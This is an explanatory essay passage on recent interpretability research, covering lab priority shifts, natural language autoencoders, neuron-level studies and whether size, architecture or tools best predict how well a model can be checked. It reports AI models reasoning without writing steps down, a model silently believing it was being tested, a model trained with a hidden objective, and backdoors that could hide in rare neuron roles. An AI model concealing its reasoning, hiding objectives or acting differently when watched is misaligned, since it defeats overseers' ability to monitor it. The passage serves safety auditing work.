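Leading research groups have largely stopped waiting for a complete explanation of how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Jack Lindsey, first author of the study that applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). His team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

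One reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This gives some support to using a weak overseer, because a company has a better chance of seeing what a model is doing if the model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. But this advantage comes from limited ability, which the company would have to test for rather than infer from a parameter count.

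*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising new tool for translating activations into ordinary language. The researchers train two copies of the model they want to study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A better reconstruction means the description contained more information about the activation. Training does not directly reward accurate explanations, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods.

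They used the tool on two Haiku models and on Claude Opus 4.6. Before Anthropic released Opus, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic now monitors its products with systems based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An earlier exercise shows how much access matters. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the parameters and the training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. All four teams studied the same model, so its size doesn't explain the difference. With natural language autoencoders, AI agents can now sometimes succeed at a similar task without the training data.

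### Size, architecture or tools

Recent work on individual neurons has also weakened the claim that small models are easier to understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. In a tiny model with a single layer, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a separate project at OpenAI, researchers who had automated neuron explanations found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure. Using better tools on Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The results were similar in models with trillions of parameters.

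These percentages depend on what counts as one job, and the studies used different scoring methods, so the rise is not a precise measure of progress. Still, if size were the main obstacle, the single-layer model should have been the easiest to understand.

Cammarata also looked at the effects of size and architecture separately in an image model. Researchers had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had one for each kind. If language models work the same way, a small code-reviewing model might use one neuron for several kinds of bug, which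 could make it harder to see that the model misses just one kind.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. AI agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote a short description of each one they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predictions made from the descriptions could also repair 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing a neuron. Agents can study far more neurons than people could, so small models gain less of an advantage from having fewer. But the descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active, and some neurons have rare second roles, such as one that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally responds to tornadoes. A backdoor could depend on such a role.

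The available tools are therefore the best guide to how well a company can check a model for a problem it can describe. These tools include access to the model's internals, a clean parent model for comparison and examples of the behaviour to look for. Architecture matters more for complete explanations, since the most convincing ones come from models that researchers designed to be readable. Parameter count is the weakest guide of the three, although it does affect the cost of checking. A natural language autoencoder needs two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model for the software company's small candidate, and two copies of a model 50 times that size for the large one.

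The company might even find the downloaded model easier to study at first, because researchers have already released such tools for popular open models, and the company could adapt one made for the original. It would have to build the tools for its own model itself, but it could run them on every version saved during training and see when a worrying change first appeared.
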